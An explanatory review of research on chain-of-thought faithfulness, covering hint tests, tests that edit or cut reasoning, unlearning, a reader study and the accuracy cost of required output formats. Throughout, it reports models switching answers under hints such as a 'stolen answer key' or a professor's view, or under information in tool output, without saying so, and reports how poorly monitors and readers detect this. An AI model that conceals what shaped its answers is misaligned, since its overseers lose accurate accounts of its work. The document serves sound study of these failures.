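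The hint may not have caused some of those 42 switches, because almost any change to a prompt can shift an answer. The 40 stray switches went to two options that no hint pointed to, or about 20 each. So perhaps 20 of the 120 would have landed on the hinted option anyway, and in those cases there was no influence to report. If none of those 20 mentions the hint, the rate among answers that the hint did change is 78 out of 100.

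### The first results

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For one hint, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the order of the options.

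*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Those rates are low, but older kinds of model may do worse. Barez and colleagues cite a separate comparison by James Chua and Owain Evans, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training, only 7%.

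### Twelve open-weight models

These early studies covered only a few models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The test used 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs.

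Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The table shows the five hints that consisted of added text.

| Hint | What the added text claimed | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model had picked this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Professor | A Stanford expert believed this option was right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
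| Metadata | Tags gave this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | Unauthorized access to the answer key had revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved a wrong answer to position A. It produced only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the comparison.

Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. The stolen key changed the answer in 54% of its runs, and the earlier answer did so in 11%. Models were least likely to mention the two hints that apply social pressure. Young had expected them to mention the metadata and grader hints least, because those seemed subtler. He suggests that training may encourage models to flag cheating, whereas admitting that they deferred to an expert or an earlier answer may conflict with their training to reason independently.

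The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B, scored 81.0% and 56.3%. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same developer in both families where Young could compare them.

A single rate per model also hides large differences between hints. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4% of its switches but the professor hint in only 24.2%. Testing it with only the grader hint would have suggested that it almost always acknowledges what influenced its answers.

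All these rates are for the reasoning trace, and models mention hints far less often in the replies that users see. The rates also don't show how today's leading commercial models behave, since their developers release only summaries of the traces. Anthropic has reported in its system cards that newer Claude models make little use of such hints, which leaves few changed answers to score. The 25% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore a poor estimate for its successors, whose rates could be higher or lower.

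### Influences that arrive through a tool

In the standard test, the hint is in the user's message. A model working as an assistant also reads emails, notes and web pages, which it receives as tool output. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how the hint reaches the model in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an answer could lean towards one of two sides. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model could learn that the user was liberal or conservative. This information came either as a direct summary or as raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to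 the user, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the information.

In all 15 open-weight models, this decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the information came through a tool, with gaps from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. It also appeared less often in every model when the preference had to be inferred. The models could usually interpret the raw material correctly. In a separate task, 11 of them identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

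A low rate of disclosure does not always mean a lot of hidden influence. Gema and colleagues also calculate how often an answer follows the preference silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state it)

Suppose one model follows the preference in 10% of its answers and states this in 20% of those, so 8% of all its answers follow the preference without stating it. Another model follows the preference in 60% of its answers and states this in 70% of those, which leaves 18% that follow it without stating it. The second model states the influence at a higher rate but still produces more than twice as many answers with an unstated influence. The OLMo models resemble the first model when the information comes through a tool. Across the 15 models, following the preference without stating it was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for tool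 output than for user messages.

Some of this silent following may be coincidence. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that ignored the user and always took a side would match the preference half the time. The measured rates of following, averaged over the models, were 43% to 58%. The researchers reduced the problem by keeping only cases where the same model had not taken a firm position without the information. But if models ignore tool output more often than user messages, a larger share of the matches with tool output will be accidental, and the models' reasoning will seem to omit an influence that did not exist.

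Simple instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because models followed user messages silently more often. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

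The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, read whole conversations, including the assistant's reasoning, and score how far the assistant had tailored its answer. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would score the tailored one higher 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the reasoning lowered this rate by at most 2 percentage points. A reader who can see the conversation and the answer may therefore already have most of the available evidence of tailoring.

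### Who decides what counts as a mention?

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 59% in another. In Young's data it scored 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on who or what did the scoring. Differences in the hints and the model version may explain part of the spread, but Young's two figures come from the same text.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the 10,276 switches from his larger study in three ways. The first method searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "professor suggested", and found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. The second used the same search and passed whatever it missed to a panel of three models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third was Claude Sonnet 4 alone, which gave 69.7%. (The first figure needs checking, because Young's separate word-search rates for the five hints average to about 82%.)

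The methods differed most on switches to an answer suggested by a professor. The combined method found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of these switches, and Sonnet found one in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined method found one, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. In a typical example from Young, the model writes that the professor suggested B, describes a careful analysis, and says it also arrived at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet does not, because the text presents the professor's view as incidental.

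Young considers both readings defensible. The mention of the hint is useful to a reviewer as a warning that someone had suggested an answer. But the data include only cases where the answer changed once the hint was there, so the claim of an independent analysis is probably misleading. Sonnet's stricter reading is closer to faithfulness as defined at the start, because an account must describe each cause's role correctly to be faithful.

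The choice of method can also change which model looks best:

| Model | Combined method | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

In *Lie to Me*, Young writes that the rankings remain stable across the two methods, but the table shows that the models in the middle change rank. The worst model is the same under both methods.

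No human readers labelled any of these cases, so nobody knows which method is most accurate. For this reason, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the hint test out of their comparison of faithfulness measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. That may be too cautious, because comparisons made with a single method can still be informative as long as they hold when a different judge scores the same data. When Gema and colleagues rescored their data with a second judge model, the rates rose for all 15 models, but the main differences between tools and user messages, and between stated and inferred preferences, remained.

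### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Even if researchers could count every mention of an influence perfectly, they would still disagree about what an omission means. Barez and colleagues treat omissions as strong evidence that a chain of thought does not explain the answer. Their best argument is that a model processes information along many routes at once, whereas a written chain is a single sequence. To answer 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the fact, recognize the eight times table and calculate the division at the same time. One line of text can describe at most one of these routes, so omissions of real influences are to be expected and may persist in larger models.

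Barez and colleagues worry about how people use a model's written reasoning. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and its written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe this text will look for the fault in detection rather than classification. Barez and colleagues still consider written reasoning useful for communication, but they want separate tests of cause and effect before anyone treats it as an explanation.

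Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly labels incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They reason that any readable text has to leave out most of the computation, so leaving out one influence doesn't show that the rest of the text is false. When they ran the test on three small models, at least 80% of the cases where a hint switched the model's answer failed. They then deleted the reasoning or made the model unlearn a step, to check whether the reasoning was still connected to the answer. They found signs of a connection in many of the failed cases, and in more than half for some models.

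They also sampled each question 128 times. If n samples switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one of the small models, Gemma 3 4B, this reached nearly 90% for the professor hint at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava infer that the model's reasoning takes the hint into account but often has no room to mention it.

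The repeated-sampling result is the weakest part of the researchers' case. Suppose only 2 of 20 samples mention the hint. The formula then gives the chance that at least one of k samples mentions it as 10% for one sample, 45% for five and 97% for sixteen, so a high figure at k = 16 is compatible with a model that almost never mentions the hint. A reviewer normally sees one sample. The extra budget also went to more attempts rather than longer ones, so the result does not show that the model left out the hint for lack of space. In addition, the model that judged mentions had a precision of 36%, so nearly two thirds of the mentions it reported were not real. The researchers repeated the deletion and unlearning tests on cases with no hint words and got the same findings, but they do not report doing this for the repeated samples.

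Their strongest evidence comes from moving the reasoning to another prompt. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that did not mention it. They placed it after the original question, without the hint, and measured how much likelier the hinted answer became:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | question, reasoning written without it)

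For the professor hint, the average effect was above zero in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so the written reasoning carried some of the hint's influence to the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made. Results were more mixed for two larger models. For Qwen3 32B, reasoning written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

In the bakery example, this would mean that the professor's opinion leads the model to write 112 in step 2, which then leads it to 12. Step 2 is part of the cause, as Zaman and Srivastava would point out, but the reader still doesn't learn that the professor's opinion is why the model wrote 112 and changed its answer. The explanation is unfaithful if it must include every causally important factor, though it may be faithful if it only has to describe accurately the causes it includes. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a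 missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, but that is little help to a reader who needs to know whether anything important is missing.

The simple hints also limit what either side can claim. A model can copy a professor's answer without working through any steps, so the hint can influence the answer without the model writing anything about it. Gema and colleagues note that results may differ for tasks where using the information takes many steps, because a model may then have to write them down.

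### What a reviewer can conclude

Reviewers cannot detect an unstated influence by checking the listed steps one by one, because they are checking whether each line is sound, and the hint is not in any line. The missing afternoon sales in the bakery problem were hard to notice, but a reviewer could find them by comparing the solution with the question. Leaving out any mention of the professor creates no such gap, because the solution is complete without it.

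A hint that points to the wrong answer, 12, forces an error that a careful reviewer can catch, but when the hint points to the right answer, 16, there may be no error to find. Models may also be least likely to acknowledge helpful hints. Young cites a study by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

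Having a model review a chain of thought does not reliably show whether it is faithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, had a model judge the faithfulness of chains of thought written by Qwen3. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 across five datasets, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations averaged 0.75, but most reviewers have no access to those activations.

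Reasoning that mentions no improper influence is still weak evidence that there was none, and this evidence is stronger when models mention such influences more often. Suppose a stray hint changed 200 of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning behind the other 800 never mentions it. If models mention the hint in 70% of the changed cases, 860 answers have reasoning that doesn't mention it, and the hint changed 60 of those, or 7%. If they mention it in 25% of the changed cases, the hint changed 150 of 950, or 16%. In the second case, a reviewer learns almost nothing from the lack of a mention, since the hint changed 20% of all the answers.

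A better check is to run the question again without the suspected influence and see whether the answer changes, as researchers do in the hint test. Researchers know what to remove because they planted the hint, but someone reviewing an assistant's work may never have seen the emails the assistant read.

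## Do the written steps determine the answer?

Researchers use the hint test to look for influences that the steps leave out. They can also test the steps themselves by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has solved the bakery problem correctly, with 108 in step 2 and 16 as its answer. A researcher replaces 108 with 112 and has the model continue from there. If it now answers 12, it is using the changed number. If it still answers 16, it either ignored step 2 or corrected it.

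### Four ways to tamper with a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests of this kind. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A typical chain of reasoning had four sentences.

| Change to the reasoning | What it tests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer | Whether the model needed the rest of the text | Whether the text before the cut gives the model's real reasons |
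| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Whether the model follows what is written | Whether a model that keeps its answer ignored the mistake or noticed it |
| Reword it | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Whether the meaning matches the model's real reasons |
| Replace it with dots | Whether extra tokens alone improve accuracy | Whether the model does unstated work while writing real sentences |

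The model's reliance on its reasoning varied widely. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Reliance was not closely related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the model relied on it more there than on any other set except AQuA.

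In one example, an inserted mistake clearly affected the model's answer. The problem involved a population in which 30% owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

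Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and adding dots instead of reasoning did not raise it. This model therefore seems to have benefited from the content of the reasoning, not from its exact wording or the extra tokens alone.

Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models also relied on reasoning less for easier addition problems. This is probably because they could already solve those problems without written steps. If so, reasoning may have little effect on how today's much stronger models answer something as simple as the bakery problem.

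The inserted-mistake test is harder to interpret for reasoning models, which often correct themselves. A model might write, "Three quarters of 144 is 112. No, it's 108," and then answer 16. The test would count this as ignoring the reasoning because the answer stayed the same, even though the model corrected the mistake in its written steps.

### When does the model settle on its answer?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding out when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B had reached their answers: interrupting the model and making it answer, and training probes to predict the final answer from its internal activations. They also had a monitor read the text for signs of the answer.

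On easy MMLU questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the final answer far earlier than the monitor. Boppana and colleagues call the text after the probes can predict the answer *performative*, because the model is already confident but keeps producing text that doesn't show its answer. They found more signs of genuine reasoning on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. Stopping the model once a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

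Those savings suggest that much of the later text on MMLU had little effect on the answer. But the probes also detected large shifts in some responses, and expressions of doubt or sudden insight appeared almost only in those. A sentence such as "Wait, that's wrong" may therefore reflect real uncertainty, even if much of the text around it is performative.

Forcing an early answer can also hide how useful the preceding reasoning is. In *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), weaker models received part of a stronger model's trace and had to solve the same problem. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, came only once the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. The earlier text helped, but the models usually needed to reason further to reach the answer.

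On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by contrast, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, even when the models had to respond immediately. The models could often draw on what they already knew. These experiments passed traces between models, so the percentages may differ for a model reading its own trace. The experiments still show that a late change in a forced answer can mean either that the model has just finished working out the problem or that it has just read the answer in the trace.

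### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model finish. They took a reasoning trace, stopped it just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning and compared their answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of answers:

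importance = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a after a different sentence, and q(a) is the share after the original one. Suppose that after "Three quarters of 144 is 112", 90% of continuations answer 12 and 10% answer 16. After a different sentence, 10% answer 12 and 90% answer 16. The importance is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. If the shares were the same after both sentences, the importance would be 0.

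A correct calculation can have almost no importance by this measure. The original solution used 108, but if the model doesn't write "Three quarters of 144 is 108", it may write "A quarter of 144 is 36, so 36 were left" and still reach 16. A sentence with low importance was therefore replaceable, but the model may still have used it.

When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model continue, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. The results differed partly because a calculation is often predictable once earlier steps have set out what to calculate.

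For example, one problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first worked toward 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, since the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. To reach 19, the model has to reconsider its approach, and the arithmetic after that is easy.

The evidence comes mainly from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so a change of plan could easily change the answer. They also excluded sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer. Plans may matter less in problems where the approach is obvious.

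Replacing a sentence once can also make it seem less important than it is, because the model may write the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes counting the interventions needed to keep an idea out of the trace, and comparing answers only when the idea never appears there.

### Making the model unlearn a step

A model can still use a fact it knows, such as that copper conducts electricity, after that fact is deleted from its written reasoning. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore adjusted the model's parameters to make one reasoning step less likely, then asked the question again and had the model answer without reasoning. If the answer changed, they took this as evidence that the step reflected knowledge the model had used. They call this *parametric faithfulness*.

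The researchers tested four models with up to about 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They also checked whether unlearning a step harmed a model's other abilities. For Llama 3 8B, 96% to 98% of answers to other questions stayed the same, depending on the dataset, and the model's MMLU score barely changed.

Even this small amount of damage matters, because a whole chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If unlearning a step changes the answer by accident 2% to 4% of the time, and the accidents are independent, a five-step chain would count as faithful by accident about 10% to 18% of the time. A chain could also count as faithful when only one of its five steps mattered.

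If the answer stays the same after unlearning, the reasoning may be unfaithful. But the model may also have had another valid route to the answer, or the unlearning may have missed the knowledge it used. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their result as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The test also measures something slightly different from the others. The model gives its new answer without writing any reasoning, so the test shows whether a step matches knowledge the model uses when answering directly, but not whether writing the step led to the original answer. It therefore suits questions about facts better than calculations such as the bakery problem, where a model may need to write down intermediate results.

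### Measuring dependence between all the steps

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) propose a way to score a whole chain. A language model first identifies which earlier steps each step needs. In the bakery solution, for example, step 4 needs only step 3 and the question. The researchers then compare how the model being tested predicts step 4 when it can see all the earlier steps, only step 3, or none of them.

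If removing steps 1 and 2 changes the prediction, the model was relying on more than the stated support for step 4. If removing step 3 as well changes it further, the model was relying on that support. The unfaithfulness score is:

unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the support / (dependence beyond the support + dependence on the support)

The researchers also measure how much of the dependence involves steps that the solution never uses, such as an observation that 144 rolls make 12 dozen.

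For Qwen3-30B, an open model, the average unfaithfulness score on MATH was about 18% for the whole chain and 3.1% for the final answer. To test the measure, Liu and colleagues told the model that an expert agreed with its answer and instructed it not to mention this. The final-answer score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, and from 2.9% to 6.2% and from 5.5% to 7.7% on two other datasets.

The score moved in the expected direction, but it measures only dependence on earlier steps, so it does not directly measure the expert's influence. It may also count harmless dependence, such as copying the phrasing or layout of an earlier step. A score of 18% does not mean that 18% of the reasoning is false or hidden.

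The unfaithfulness score had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right, so it would be a poor way to find wrong answers. When models answered again with all the steps that led nowhere removed, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

### Do the tests agree?

If all these tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues, whose comparison of faithfulness measures left out the hint test, tried this with three small models. Training a model on one test that alters the text improved its result on another such test in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, about half of the comparisons would show improvement by chance.

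Training on the unlearning test improved results on the text tests more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The tests therefore overlap, but passing one does not guarantee passing another.

The tests also agree poorly with people's judgments of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues used early answering to identify unfaithful chains written by Qwen3. The test's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.72 across five datasets (guessing scores 0.5). Four of the datasets came from FaithCoT-Bench, whose experts labeled chains based on signs in the text such as skipped steps, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels.

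Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no independent record of the model's reasoning to check their tests against. Later methods have not fully solved this problem. Outside researchers also cannot edit a commercial model's reasoning when its developer releases only summaries.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify these dependencies by reading. They gave 50 multiple-choice questions to each of 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree. The questions used traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy GSM8K problems.

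Each question showed part of a trace and marked one sentence as the target. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write a different target sentence. To find the correct answer, the researchers had removed each earlier sentence in turn, left the others in place and had the model write the target sentence again. They always used the model's most likely next token, so random sampling could not cause a change. Another model judged whether the new sentence differed in meaning from the original.

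In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence restating the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

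The correct answer was C, although B seems the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. After the researchers removed B, the model could still find that length in the question. Removing C changed the start of the model's next sentence to "So first, maybe I should find".

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did those who used AI more often. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds per question, but taking longer did not help. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same option, that option was correct 40% of the time.

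Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% for Qwen3's, which is below chance, so people were not simply guessing. They may have been looking for the sentence that logically supported the target, as they would in a human argument, and this sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In a problem about a dance class, where the logical support was also the cause, most people correctly saw that "16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on the model's decision to calculate 25% of 16. In another problem, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" only if its trace had opened with "Okay, let's see," a connection few readers would expect.

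Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning. But their definition of dependence covers only whether removing one sentence changes a later one. They did not test whether the final answer changed, and both models had solved all the problems correctly. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model could still have worked out that James runs 540 metres. If every continuation gave that answer, the remark would have zero importance on Bogdan and colleagues' measure.

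The results still matter for anyone who tries to explain a model's behaviour by reading its trace. Participants knew what they were looking for, received a hint showing how the new sentence would begin, and could earn a bonus for a high score. Readers in Lim and colleagues' study also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. From a citation such as "uses steps 1 and 2", a reviewer can learn what a step needs to be valid, but not which words caused the model to write it.

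### Can the format make reasoning more faithful?

If a model can see a suggested answer while it writes its steps, the suggestion can influence every step. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this by splitting a question into subquestions and having the model answer each one separately (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023).

For the bakery problem, the model might first receive only "What is 6 × 24?" and answer 144. It would then receive "What is three quarters of 144?" in a new context, without the original question or the earlier conversation. Finally, it would receive the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and answer the original question.

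The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with answering subquestions in a single context. They used an early Claude model and 1,200 questions from four datasets.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
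| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts gave the best result on all three faithfulness tests, but accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower than with a chain of thought. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, which may explain part of the lower accuracy.

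Isolation helps most clearly when a user suggests a wrong answer. If the user says that 12 rolls are left, a model working in one context can write 112 in step 2 so that the final answer is 12. If the model is given only "What is three quarters of 144?", the suggestion can't lead it to write 112 instead of 108. The suggestion can still influence the choice of subquestions and the final answer.

When a model numbers its steps, the suggestion stays in its context. Subquestions answered in a single context are a closer comparison with numbered steps, and the suggestion did more damage in that format than with an ordinary chain of thought. The format did make answers much more sensitive to inserted mistakes, perhaps because each subquestion explicitly used the previous answer. But greater sensitivity is not always desirable, since it can also come from giving the model only part of the problem,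 which leaves it less chance to find and correct a mistake.

In a second experiment, the formats differed little. When the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was A, accuracy fell by 1.2 points with a chain of thought and by 2.8 with subquestions answered in one context. It rose by 2.1 with subquestions answered in separate contexts, which the researchers attribute to noise. Radhakrishnan and colleagues have good evidence that using separate contexts helps against a suggested answer, but not that it helps against every kind of bias.

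Liu and colleagues provide more recent evidence on numbered steps, although they did not set out to compare formats. In their main experiments, each numbered step had separate fields for its goal, reasoning and result. They repeated the MATH experiment without requiring numbers or fields, to check that their measure still worked.

| Qwen3-30B on MATH | Numbered steps with fields | Model's own layout |
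|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness of the final answer | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Unfaithfulness of the whole chain | 17.7% | 27.8% |

The scores are lower with the required structure, but the comparison is not controlled. The two experiments scored different subsets of questions. This difference alone probably does not explain the gap, since other subsets with numbered steps gave similar scores of 2.8% for the final answer and 19% to 20% for the whole chain. A more serious problem is that another model had to divide the unnumbered reasoning into steps, and the score depends on where it put the boundaries.

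The result field may also lower the score by itself. If the last step ends with "Result: 16", the model can get the final answer almost entirely from that line. This makes the answer's immediate source clear, but the model could have copied the 16 in that line from a note in the prompt.

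## Does requiring a fixed structure make answers worse?

Answering subquestions in separate contexts made Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model less accurate, and simpler formats may also have a cost. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define it as:

format tax = accuracy with free-form output − accuracy with a required format

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly when it chooses its own layout and 74% in a required one has a format tax of 6 points. A negative format tax means the required layout improved accuracy.

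Most of the research concerns formats that programs can read, especially JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field. A bakery solution in JSON might look like this:

```
{"reasoning": "6 × 24 = 144. Three quarters of 144 is 108,
which leaves 36. 36 − 20 = 16.", "answer": 16}
```

### The instruction and the decoder

A required format can affect the answer through the instruction or through the decoder. The instruction is the part of the prompt that describes the format. A model that follows it has to solve the problem while also keeping track of fields, quotation marks and brackets. The decoder is the software that chooses each token from the probabilities the model gives it. In *constrained decoding*, the decoder rules out every token that would break the format:

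p_G(xₜ | earlier tokens) = p(xₜ | earlier tokens) · v(xₜ) / Z

Here v(xₜ) is 1 if the format allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Developers use this method because it guarantees that a program can read the output.

Suppose the format puts the answer field first and allows only a number in it. Without this constraint, the model would begin with "The" 70% of the time, "First" 20%, "12" 6% and "16" 4%. The decoder excludes the two words and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the model writes "12" 60% of the time and "16" 40%. It would usually have started by working through the problem, but the format makes it answer before writing any steps.

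### The first results and the replies to them

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML and YAML. It found that requiring a format lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally lowered it more. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, a strict format often did no harm and sometimes helped, perhaps because it limited the model to valid options.

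Some losses occurred because the reasoning came too late to help. With OpenAI's JSON mode on, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every reply to a task that required joining the last letters of several words. Other losses may have come from parsing errors rather than poor reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 87% to 23% when it had to use JSON with specified fields, but Tam and colleagues also report that 60% of its JSON replies on GSM8K had parsing errors.

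Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the free-form and JSON prompts were not equivalent. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Measured accuracy also depended on how the final answers were extracted. On one set of recorded replies, it was 57% using a second model, as Tam and colleagues did, 35% using a strict search for the requested wording, and 61% using a more flexible search.

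When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output scored 1 to 4 points higher than free-form output. Kurt's company, .txt, works on structured generation, and the rerun covered only one small model. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, got similar results for that model but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% with free-form output and 80% to 90% with three kinds of structured output. With worked examples in the prompt, the gap grew to between 23 and 30 points. Kurt was therefore right about the flaws in the original experiment, but even with fair prompts, structured output sometimes lowers accuracy.

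### How much of the loss comes from the instruction?

Lee and colleagues separated the two sources by giving models the same format instruction with and without constrained decoding. They tested six open-weight and four commercial models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown (plain text with simple headings) and LaTeX (a typesetting language), each with one part for the reasoning and one for the answer.

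Testing six open-weight models on three tasks in four formats, each with and without constrained decoding, gave 144 comparisons with free-form output. Accuracy was significantly lower in 72 of them and significantly higher in only 4. The losses were most consistent in mathematics, where 40 of 48 comparisons showed a loss.

The table gives each model's average change in percentage points across the tasks and formats.

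| Model | Free-form accuracy | Instruction only | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
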